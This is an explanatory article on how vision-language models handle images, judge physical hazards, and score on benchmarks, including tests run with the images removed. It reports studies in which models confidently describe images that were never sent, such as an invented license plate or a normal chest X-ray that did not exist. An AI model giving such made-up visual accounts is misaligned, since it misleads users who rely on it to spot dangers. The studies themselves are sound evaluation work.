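# Hazard recognition by vision-language models, and what it implies for machine perception

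## What does a chatbot do when it is shown a picture?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Multimodal chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on VLMs, so a person can attach a photograph, ask a question about it and get a short written answer. Some of these questions concern safety. Hazard recognition is the task of telling from an image whether it contains a hazard, meaning a visible source of potential physical harm to people or property. A hazard can look ordinary, like a pot handle that juts over the edge of a stove in a kitchen where everything is in its usual place. An anomaly is something unexpected, such as a sofa on a lawn, and may be harmless.

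Software that labels objects in photographs is much older than these chatbots, but for a long time it mostly chose from a fixed list. Asking open-ended questions about any picture became common in 2023. That April, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University published LLaVA, which joined an existing image network to an existing language model and was trained to follow instructions about pictures. In September, OpenAI added GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to ChatGPT. Within six weeks, Wen, Yang and colleagues had tested the 25 September release on road scenes for *On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)* (2023). Their tasks ranged from naming the weather to deciding what a driver should do next.

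As of November 2026, the leading models that accept images come from three American companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its page *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises the model's reading of detailed images and PDFs. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra takes text and images and answers in text, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 family consists of Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and TecAdmin's blog roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the last three to between 10 and 18 November.

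All of these are closed models. Users can reach them only through the developer's product or interface, and the developer does not release the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and further train the weights of an open-weight model. (People often call such models open-source, but the term is loose because many developers release the weights without the training data.) LLaVA was open-weight, and so is Gemma 4, a current model whose variants all accept images, according to Google Cloud's *Google models*. The difference matters for testing hazard recognition because once a developer shuts down a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, o1 and o3 for shutdown, and Google has already shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

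### One photograph, from pixels to answer

Suppose someone photographs a pan smoking on a stove and asks a chatbot, "Is this dangerous?" A typical phone picture is 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. That makes about 36.6 million numbers. Apart from the question, the model gets no other information about the scene. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models do not receive the file's metadata, such as when and where the picture was taken.

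The chatbot usually shrinks the picture first, because larger pictures cost more and take longer to process. OpenAI publishes its resizing rules for each model. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the company's limits, and its *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact procedure, with code. The table below shows the sizes these rules produce for the kitchen photograph. The third column tracks the mark on the stove's knob that shows whether the burner is on. The mark is 60 pixels wide in the original.

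| Model and setting | Photograph after resizing | Width of the knob mark | Image tokens charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,024 × 768 | 15 pixels | 765 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 19 pixels | 1,564 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 33 pixels | 4,740 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 8 pixels | 231 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,032 × 3,024 | 60 pixels | 14,364 |

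So a test of GPT-4o on small hazards was in part a test of a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and some of what looks like progress since then may simply be more pixels. The setting can matter as much as the model: the low setting leaves GPT-6 Astra with a smaller picture than GPT-4o had. (These are the rules for software that calls the models directly. A phone app may compress the photograph before it sends it.)

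Google limits each image to a number of tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input, and does not give sizes in pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 1,120 tokens for a still image by default in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. A frame of video gets 70. A video of the smoking pan therefore adds movement, but each frame gets a sixteenth of the tokens that a single photograph gets by default.

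Next the software cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and Anthropic's use 28 by 28. For a recent Claude model, the system adds 21 blank rows of pixels to the bottom of the kitchen picture so that the last patches are whole, then divides it into 79 columns and 60 rows of patches. The knob mark, now 33 pixels wide, covers a patch or two. In the older Claude models it would be 19 pixels wide and could fit inside one patch with parts of the knob and stove.

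Wen and colleagues seem to have found the same problem with GPT-4V. They asked it to describe the traffic lights in a street scene, including their countdown timers. When the lights were small and far away, the model assigned a countdown of 4 to a red arrow and missed the arrow's real countdown of 2. When the lights filled much of the picture, it correctly gave 4 to the green light and 2 to the red arrow. The model could therefore read the timers when they were large enough, but this single example doesn't prove that resolution caused the error, because enlarging the lights also removed the distracting street around them.

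The developers' guides describe only the patches and the token counts. The rest of this description is based on open-weight models of the LLaVA type. Closed models probably work similarly, though their makers may have changed any part of the process.

An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Its layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a grey smear comes to reflect the pan beneath it and the extractor hood above. This context allows the model to identify the smear as smoke or steam. Detail can also be lost at this stage, even when the pixels were sharp. Many encoders learned by matching photographs to their captions. Matching a photograph to "a pan on a stove" depends heavily on the pan and hardly at all on the angle of a knob, so the encoder may not learn to preserve that angle.

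The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It was built for text, which it handles as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and inside the model each token is itself a vector. A connecting layer does the conversion. In the first LLaVA this was a single matrix: if *z* is the encoder's vector for one patch and *W* a table of learned numbers, the language model receives

*h* = *Wz*

where *h* has the same length as the vector for a word. Later models use somewhat larger connectors, and some merge neighbouring patches at this point to save computation, which is one more place where the knob mark can blur into its surroundings. After the conversion, the photograph is a long run of word-like vectors alongside the question "Is this dangerous?"

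From there on the process is ordinary text generation. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the image, the question and the answer so far:

*P*(next token | image, question, answer so far)

The model picks a token, adds it to the answer and repeats. The formula also shows where expectations from language come in. Two of the three things after the bar are text, and the model's training on text has already made some continuations likely before the image has any effect, which is called the language prior. For example, if the haze above the pan could be smoke or steam, the word "dangerous" in the question favours smoke, because people who write about danger and pans mostly write about fires. If the owner had asked "What's for dinner?", the question would have favoured steam. Once the word "smoke" is in the answer, every later token depends on it, so a doubtful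 reading of a few grey patches can lead to a confident paragraph about grease fires. A model can even produce a fluent answer about a picture it never received.

Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. According to TecAdmin, users cannot turn this off in Fable 5.2. Reasoning may well help a model infer "dangerous" from "smoke". But it works on the same image tokens, so it cannot recover a knob mark lost in resizing unless the system also has a tool that crops the original photograph and feeds in the crop as a new image.

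### What "image understanding" covers

Understanding the kitchen photograph involves at least six separate tasks, and a chatbot can fail at any of them even after doing the earlier ones correctly.

| Task | Question about the kitchen | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | What is in the picture? | The answer lists steam where there is smoke |
| Locating | Which burner is the pan on? | Right objects, wrong burner |
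| Counting | How many burners are lit? | Two, when three are lit |
| Relating | Does the towel touch the burner or hang behind it? | Towel and burner both found, the gap between them missed |
| Judging danger | Could this hurt someone? | Smoke, towel and flame all reported, and the scene passed off as ordinary cooking |
| Advising | What should I do? | A correct warning, then advice to pour water on burning oil, which spreads the fire |

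The failures in the table are invented, but the gaps between tasks are real. In an example from Anthropic's collection of recipes for developers, a Claude model describes a group photograph of dogs. It lists their black, white, brown and gray coats and notes that they are all facing the camera, but it counts ten dogs when there are nine. GPT-4V showed a similar gap with road scenes. Wen and colleagues gave it four photographs of one intersection in different weather, and it got the weather right in all four, with sensible reasons such as shadows and wet streets. Yet the same model could not sort out the distant traffic lights. The contrast makes some sense because signs of the weather are spread across thousands of patches, while a countdown timer occupies very few.

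A single row of the table can cover two different abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating buttons and other elements in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI's guide to image input, which covers the same model, still warns of trouble with precise localization, such as chess positions. Anthropic also tells developers to treat Claude's coordinates as approximate and check them before use. A tester who wants to know whether a model can find the gap between a towel and a flame would learn little from its score on screenshots. The same is true of chart-reading scores, such as the 73.4% Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 on a test called Chartography, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

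These gaps change over time. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's guide listed analog clock faces among the things Claude might struggle to read, but the current guide doesn't mention them. The Understanding AI newsletter's June 2026 article *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* describes a retest of problems that had stumped the best models a year earlier. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of them, while Google's Gemini models could not. The article still rates the two better models' geometric reasoning as equal to young children's.

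Unlike the first four tasks, judging danger requires more information than the picture contains. Smoke from a pan is normal when someone is searing a steak but alarming when the kitchen is empty, and a photograph may not show which is the case because the cook may be standing just outside the frame. A photograph also doesn't capture heat, smell or sound, and it shows only one instant of movement. A vehicle's perception system has a rather different job, using a continuous stream of sensor data to estimate where things are and how they move.

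A correct judgement of danger doesn't prove that the model did the earlier tasks well. A model that answers "yes, this is dangerous" to every photograph of a stove will be right about the smoking pan, even if it mistook the pan for a kettle. A tester has to include safe pictures to catch a model that always answers yes.

### Scoring a yes or no

Suppose that a tester collects 100 dangerous images and 100 safe ones, and asks a model of each whether it shows a hazard. Chatbots answer in prose, often hedged prose, so the tester either insists on a yes or no or has someone sort the answers afterwards. With invented numbers, the result might be:

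| | Model answers "dangerous" | Model answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Recall is the share of dangerous scenes that the model labels dangerous. Here it is 80 / 100 = 80%, and the other 20 scenes are misses.

The false alarm rate is the share of safe scenes that the model labels dangerous, here 30 / 100 = 30%. Papers often call it the false positive rate.

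Precision is the share of the model's warnings that are correct. The model gave 110 warnings and 80 of them were right, so precision is 80 / 110, or about 73%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 answers that are right, is (80 + 70) / 200 = 75%, but it doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. A model that missed 45 dangers and raised 5 false alarms would also score 75%, even though it would be much worse at detecting danger. Recall alone can also mislead. The model that calls every stove dangerous has a recall of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100% and its precision on this set of images is 50%.

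Unlike recall and the false alarm rate, precision also depends on the mix of safe and dangerous images. If the test keeps the same 100 dangerous images but has 900 safe ones, the same model, with a false alarm rate of 30%, gives 270 false warnings and 80 correct ones. Its precision falls to 80 / 350, or about 23%. Most real kitchens are safe most of the time, so a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous images will overstate the model's precision in real kitchens.

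## Does a high benchmark score show that the model looked at the image?

Testing a model on pictures of safe scenes shows whether it calls every stove dangerous, but not necessarily whether it works out its answers from the wording of the questions. Several popular tests of visual understanding contain enough clues in their wording for a model to do this.

### Building and scoring a visual benchmark

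A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. MMMU-Pro, one of the best known for images, is based on an earlier benchmark, MMMU. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with charts, maps, chemical structures and other pictures. Most are multiple choice with four options.

Some of these questions can be answered without their pictures. One shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the Grange, an American farmers' organization, its strongest support. Llama 3 70B, a language model that cannot take images, correctly chose "Western farmers". To remove such questions, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, gave the whole set to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the four got right more than half the time. They then drew 1,800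 questions from the remainder. Experts working with two chatbots raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and discarded 70 more questions whose link to the picture was weak or unclear.

That left 1,730 questions, each in two forms. In one, the model receives the question as text with the picture attached. In the other, it receives only a photograph or screenshot of the whole question and has to read the text from that image. The overall score is the average accuracy on the two forms. In 2024, GPT-4o got 54.0% on the first and 49.7% on the second, which averages to just under 52%. Random guessing gets about 13%, and Yue and colleagues estimated from older data that human experts would get 73 to 85%.

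All this should make it hard to score well without looking. The simplest check is to remove the image and ask the same question again. (Some testers send a black picture instead, for example with driving questions.)

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, used this check in two ways. The first was Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, with no pictures attached. One question asks for the number on a license plate. The right response is that there is no image, but Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 said it showed kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle. The team calls such an answer a mirage, to distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false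 details to an input it did receive.

GPT-5 acted as the judge and flagged every response that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses without a flag, which are confident answers given without an image. Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a mirage rate above 60%. The team then added an instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, and the rate rose to between 90 and 100% for most models. Responses from the consumer chat apps mentioned the missing image more often than those from the developer interfaces, but the words "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to cancel that advantage.

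Later tests had similar results. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models on about 19,000 samples. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 28 models answered 1,116 science questions without the images, only 9.2% of the answers stated explicitly that necessary image evidence was missing.

None of Phantom-0's eight domains is devoted to hazards, but a photograph of a stove can fail to upload just as easily as a photograph of a mole. It's hard to predict whether a model would then invent a hazard or report that there isn't one. When the Stanford team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five types, diseases were more common overall than normal results and refusals. But GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, which is like saying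 a stove is fine without having received the photograph.

### How much accuracy remains without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). In the version without images, the prompt stayed the same and still referred to the image. From the two results they calculated a mirage score:

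mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images. With images, its accuracy was 76.0%. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, is therefore 47.9 / 76.0, or 63%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the models' mirage scores were 70 to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

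The paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. This is true of GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, where the images added 28.1 points, but not of some of the paper's other results. Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) right without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its gain from images also exceeded its accuracy without them, by a smaller margin.

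A more general problem is that the mirage score gives credit for luck. Suppose a hazard test has equal numbers of dangerous and safe scenes, and a model gets 75% right with the images. Without them it could toss a coin and get 50%, for a mirage score of 67%, even if the questions contained no clues at all. VQA-RAD, as the Stanford team used it, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from chance, *c*:

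corrected score = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*)

The correction can matter a lot. For a small Qwen model, the BLINK and MathVerse benchmarks looked almost equally easy without images, at 83% and 85%, but the corrected scores were 27% and 66%. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, the corrected score depends on how many options the questions had. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, which makes *c* about 25% and the corrected score 45%. With the ten-option version, it would be about 56%. Either way, GPT-5.1 could get roughly half of its above-chance accuracy from text alone.

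Other benchmarks do much better on this check. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 tasks about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car fits between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 12%. Most of its correct answers without them were on questions with two possible answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes another such benchmark, on which six open-weight models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic question when the image was missing. So careful question writing can stop current models from scoring well without images.

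### A text-only model against radiologists

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, but left out all the images. On held-out test questions, this "super-guesser" beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

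The super-guesser had a large advantage over the radiologists because only it had practiced on questions from the same source as the test. It could learn, for instance, which kinds of answers the question writers tended to make correct. The result is therefore useful for judging ReXVQA but reveals very little about anyone's ability to read X-rays. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers routinely run a similar check before releasing a benchmark. They train a model on the text of most of the questions, test it on the rest, and repeat with different questions held out until every question has a score. Questions that the model can answer this way contain a learnable shortcut.

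### Why accuracy fell when the model had to guess

The Stanford team also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this comparison. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. This is odd, because the model received the same questions as before, plus accurate information that the image was missing.

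The additional fact probably matters because it changes the text on which every later token depends. When GPT-5.1 is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. Without that instruction, it continues as if there were a picture, describes a plausible one and chooses the option that fits. In writing the description, it can draw on patterns from training that cautious reasoning doesn't bring up. Some of these patterns may be traces of the benchmarks, which are public. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, and the prompts in the main experiment always named it. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this explanation rather than observed it inside the model. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have changed the answers in other ways.

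If the explanation is right, a tester who asks models to guess will miss many of the questions they can answer without the image. This may partly explain why MMMU-Pro's filter let so many of these questions through. Yue and colleagues made their text-only models answer even when the models replied that they needed the picture, which is close to asking for a guess. Those models were also much weaker than GPT-5.1.

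### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions that it can answer as well.
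4. Run all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks, skipping step 3. It removed about three quarters of the questions each time.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
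| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The rankings changed on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. We can't conclude much from this, because the new gap on MMMU-Pro is 1.1 points, or about five questions.

The number of removed questions also overstates how many can be answered from clues in the text. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer five options, so three models guessing independently at random would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions are a biased sample, because all three models answered them wrongly from the text alone. A model that relies partly on the text will do badly on them, which is probably why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA when random guessing would give 20%. Asadi and colleagues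 warn that the cleaned scores only allow comparisons among the models used in the cleaning.

### What happens in training and inside the model

Standard training gives a model surprisingly little reason to look. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much worse the best possible model that ignores images would do on the training objective than the best possible model that uses them. The difference is

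*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

where *H* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the items after the bar are known. Suppose that nearly every training photograph with the question "Is the stove on?" shows a lit burner. The question alone then leaves little uncertainty, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring the photograph. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one.

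Ahmed and colleagues added training examples that paired each question with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline all three. Across ten base models, the mirage rate fell from between 45 and 88% to between 3 and 18%. However, the models also sometimes declined good images. In four training runs of one model, this happened 3.5 to 25% of the time, which would be a serious problem in a hazard detector.

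Improvement on a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has learned to see better, either. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on geometry problems with a gray rectangle in place of every diagram. When they tested it with real diagrams, it had improved about half as much as the same model trained with real diagrams. A larger version improved 78% as much.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked each question and four paraphrases of it, both with and without the image. They labeled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the answer given without the image and used similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model, when not given the image, replied that it needed one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict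 the label from the numbers the model computes internally.

Guessing would give 50%. On VQA-RAD, simple probes reached 75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. On MMMU-Pro they reached 65% and 58%, but a classifier that used only the words of Qwen's responses reached 55%, so the probe added little for Qwen on that benchmark. Probes that received the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD. But the labels already depend on how much the answer changed without the image, which gave these probes an advantage. The image encoder and the connecting layer showed no detectable signal, which suggests that the difference arises in the language model.

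Ben-Levi and colleagues think that two separate things are going on. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the question and ignores the picture. In the other, a spurious image, it forms something like an internal picture that has no basis in the input and answers from that. To tell them apart, they measured how much the question text raises the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

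PHI = log *P*(correct answer | question) − log *P*(correct answer | bare prompt)

The average for Ovis was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the logarithm is natural, the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely, but the model still produced mirages. This result fits the idea of a spurious image, and if the idea is right, rewriting questions to remove their clues won't stop every mirage. But the evidence is only a correlation, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the internal states and seeing whether the mirages stop.

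### Whether a model uses an image that it has

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Someone who knows that fire engines are usually red can still notice that the one in a photograph is green. If they answer "red" after you take the photograph away, that shows what they expect, but not whether they looked at the photograph when they had it.

Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images. Some readers went further. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of performance, which doesn't follow if the text and the image can each be enough to answer the same question. The AI critic Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as a sign that jobs requiring visual understanding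 are probably safe for now and that home robots shouldn't be trusted. But the B-Clean results show a model using images on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.1 had failed all 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions without images, and with images it got 67.1% of them right, far more than it could have by luck, so it must have used many of the images.

A better experiment keeps the question the same and changes the picture so that the correct answer changes too. A model that uses the picture should change its answer. The experiment also needs a second picture swap that leaves the correct answer the same, because some models change their answers when they shouldn't.

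Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays depended on the image. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's and counted how many of the model's originally correct answers changed. They also asked the questions without an X-ray.

| Model | Correct answers kept with no X-ray | Changed after a swap with the same correct answer | Changed after a swap with the opposite correct answer |
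|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Declined to answer | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 42% | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64% | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 86% | 14% | 15% |

Removing the image isn't enough to test whether a model uses it. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers with no X-ray, but it changed its answers almost twice as often when the correct answer changed as when it didn't, so it was using the X-rays. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its changes had little to do with the finding in question. A fifth model, LLaVA-Med 7B, answered yes to everything. Even the three models that used the image kept about half of their answers after those answers had become wrong, so looking at the image seems to be a matter of degree.

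Swapping a single object gives similar results. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one. Six open-weight models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, although the correct answer was always no. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) made a more precise swap inside the model. After the model had written part of its answer, the paper replaced its stored representation of the image with that of another image. This can show whether the model still uses the picture at that point or only continues its own text. As a check, the paper first replaced the representation with a fresh copy from the same image, and the rest of the answer came out identical in all 59 trials.

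Ye and colleagues score such swaps in pairs, giving a model credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score 25%. The same method works for hazards. A tester could photograph a pot with its handle over the edge of the stove, turn the handle inward, photograph it again, and ask "Is this dangerous?" about each picture. A model that answers from the question or the general look of a kitchen will get one picture in this contrastive pair wrong.

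## How well do current models count, trace, locate and compare?

A model that uses both pictures of the pot can still misjudge the danger in one of them if it mistakes where the handle ends. Judging danger often depends on small visual skills such as locating an edge, counting people, following a cable to its socket, or comparing two views of the same machine. Researchers mostly test these skills with puzzles, which have exact answers and require very little knowledge of the world.

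### Puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues published a set of 388 such puzzles in *Baby Vision* (January 2026). They took the 22 task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. Some puzzles involve counting the cubes in a stack, and others involve finding the odd one out among several nearly identical patterns. A question stayed in the set only if two experts independently agreed on the answer. About two thirds of the questions aren't multiple choice, so guessing doesn't help much.

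Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 49.7%, GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, all at their highest reasoning settings. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, got 22.2%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
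| Count matching patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| Follow curves through crossings ("lines observation") | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 7.4% |
| Find what each line connects ("connect the lines") | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Find the odd one out | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 16.7% |

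The task types average only about 18 questions each, so the individual figures are rough. But luck is unlikely to explain why Gemini scored 83% on one line-following task and 13% on another. A model that can trace a line in one kind of drawing may fail in a slightly different one.

In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. Gemini described the routes in detail ("it curves down and forms the outermost path"), but it switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think such errors occur because the model turns shapes into words and reasons from the words. A description such as "the outermost path on the left" may not identify one line among several after they cross.

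This explanation comes from reading the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached the answer. If words were the only problem, drawing the answer should help. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of three, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of them solved any of the maze or line-connecting puzzles. This suggests that avoiding words isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because image generators are different models with their own weaknesses.

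The paper emphasizes a comparison with children. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version during a 45-minute class. Gemini was the only model that consistently outscored the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four questions. With so few questions, and with all the children drawn from a single school population, it would be a mistake to assign a model an age from these results.

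BabyVision scores rose quickly. By November 2026, developers were reporting that their own models scored about 80% without tools and more than 90% when allowed to run Python code. Some of the gain probably reflects better vision, and some may reflect practice, because the puzzles are public and similar ones are easy to make. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra examples for training experiments. A better test of the underlying skills would use pictures that have not been used in training.

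### Tasks that take more than one look

ActiveVision, a benchmark from the University of Southern California, comes closer to this. Zhang, Tao and colleagues introduced it in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). It has 17 tasks with five pictures each. A program draws each puzzle from random shapes and curves, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a photorealistic picture.

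In one task, the model has to count the closed loops of rope tangled on driftwood. In another, it has to follow a rope from a marked point through many crossings and list the labels along it in order. Zhang and colleagues designed both tasks so that the answer would not be in any short description of the picture, such as "a tangle of ropes with about a dozen crossings".

Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. Their high score suggests that the image generator didn't spoil many of the puzzles. GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 puzzles right (10.6%), Gemini 3.5 Flash got 7 (8.2%) and Claude Fable 5 got 3 (3.5%). All six models tested scored zero on both rope tasks.

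More reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased the number of correct answers from two to nine, while the cost rose almost a hundredfold. With reasoning off, it also got two right without the pictures.

When counting, the models missed a larger share of the items in more crowded pictures. When tracing, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none of the 18 runs across five models completed a route on the three tasks that require an ordered list. When comparing, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. On two tasks that require identifying which parts of a pair of panels differ, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning and above raised no false alarms but missed every real difference, and a hazard detector that made the same errors would have a recall of zero.

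We shouldn't read much into the ranking of the models, since a few lucky answers could reverse it. The scoring is also strict, so when the answer is 12, a count of 11 gets no more credit than a count of 3. Models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the test, so its scores don't measure the best models in November 2026. Still, the tested models were among the leaders in July, and people got nearly everything right under the same rules.

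Vision-language models were already failing on easy-looking pictures in 2024, when *Vision Language Models Are Blind* introduced BlindTest. Zhang and colleagues describe its questions as so simple that a sighted person never misses them. They argue that such tests reveal a gap without identifying the missing ability, which they believe is active observation, or going back to the picture to check a guess and form the next one.

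### Why writing code didn't rescue the models

A program can enlarge part of a picture, isolate a color or measure a shape, tasks that a model does badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the same 85 pictures to three coding agents, systems in which a model writes programs, runs them and examines the results.

| Model | All 85 pictures, no tools | All 85, with code | 25 tracing pictures, no tools | 25 tracing pictures, with code |
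|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |

Code helped a great deal with comparing shapes, because a program can crop one shape and measure it against the others. It helped much less with tracing, and no agent solved any of the tangled loops. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per picture.

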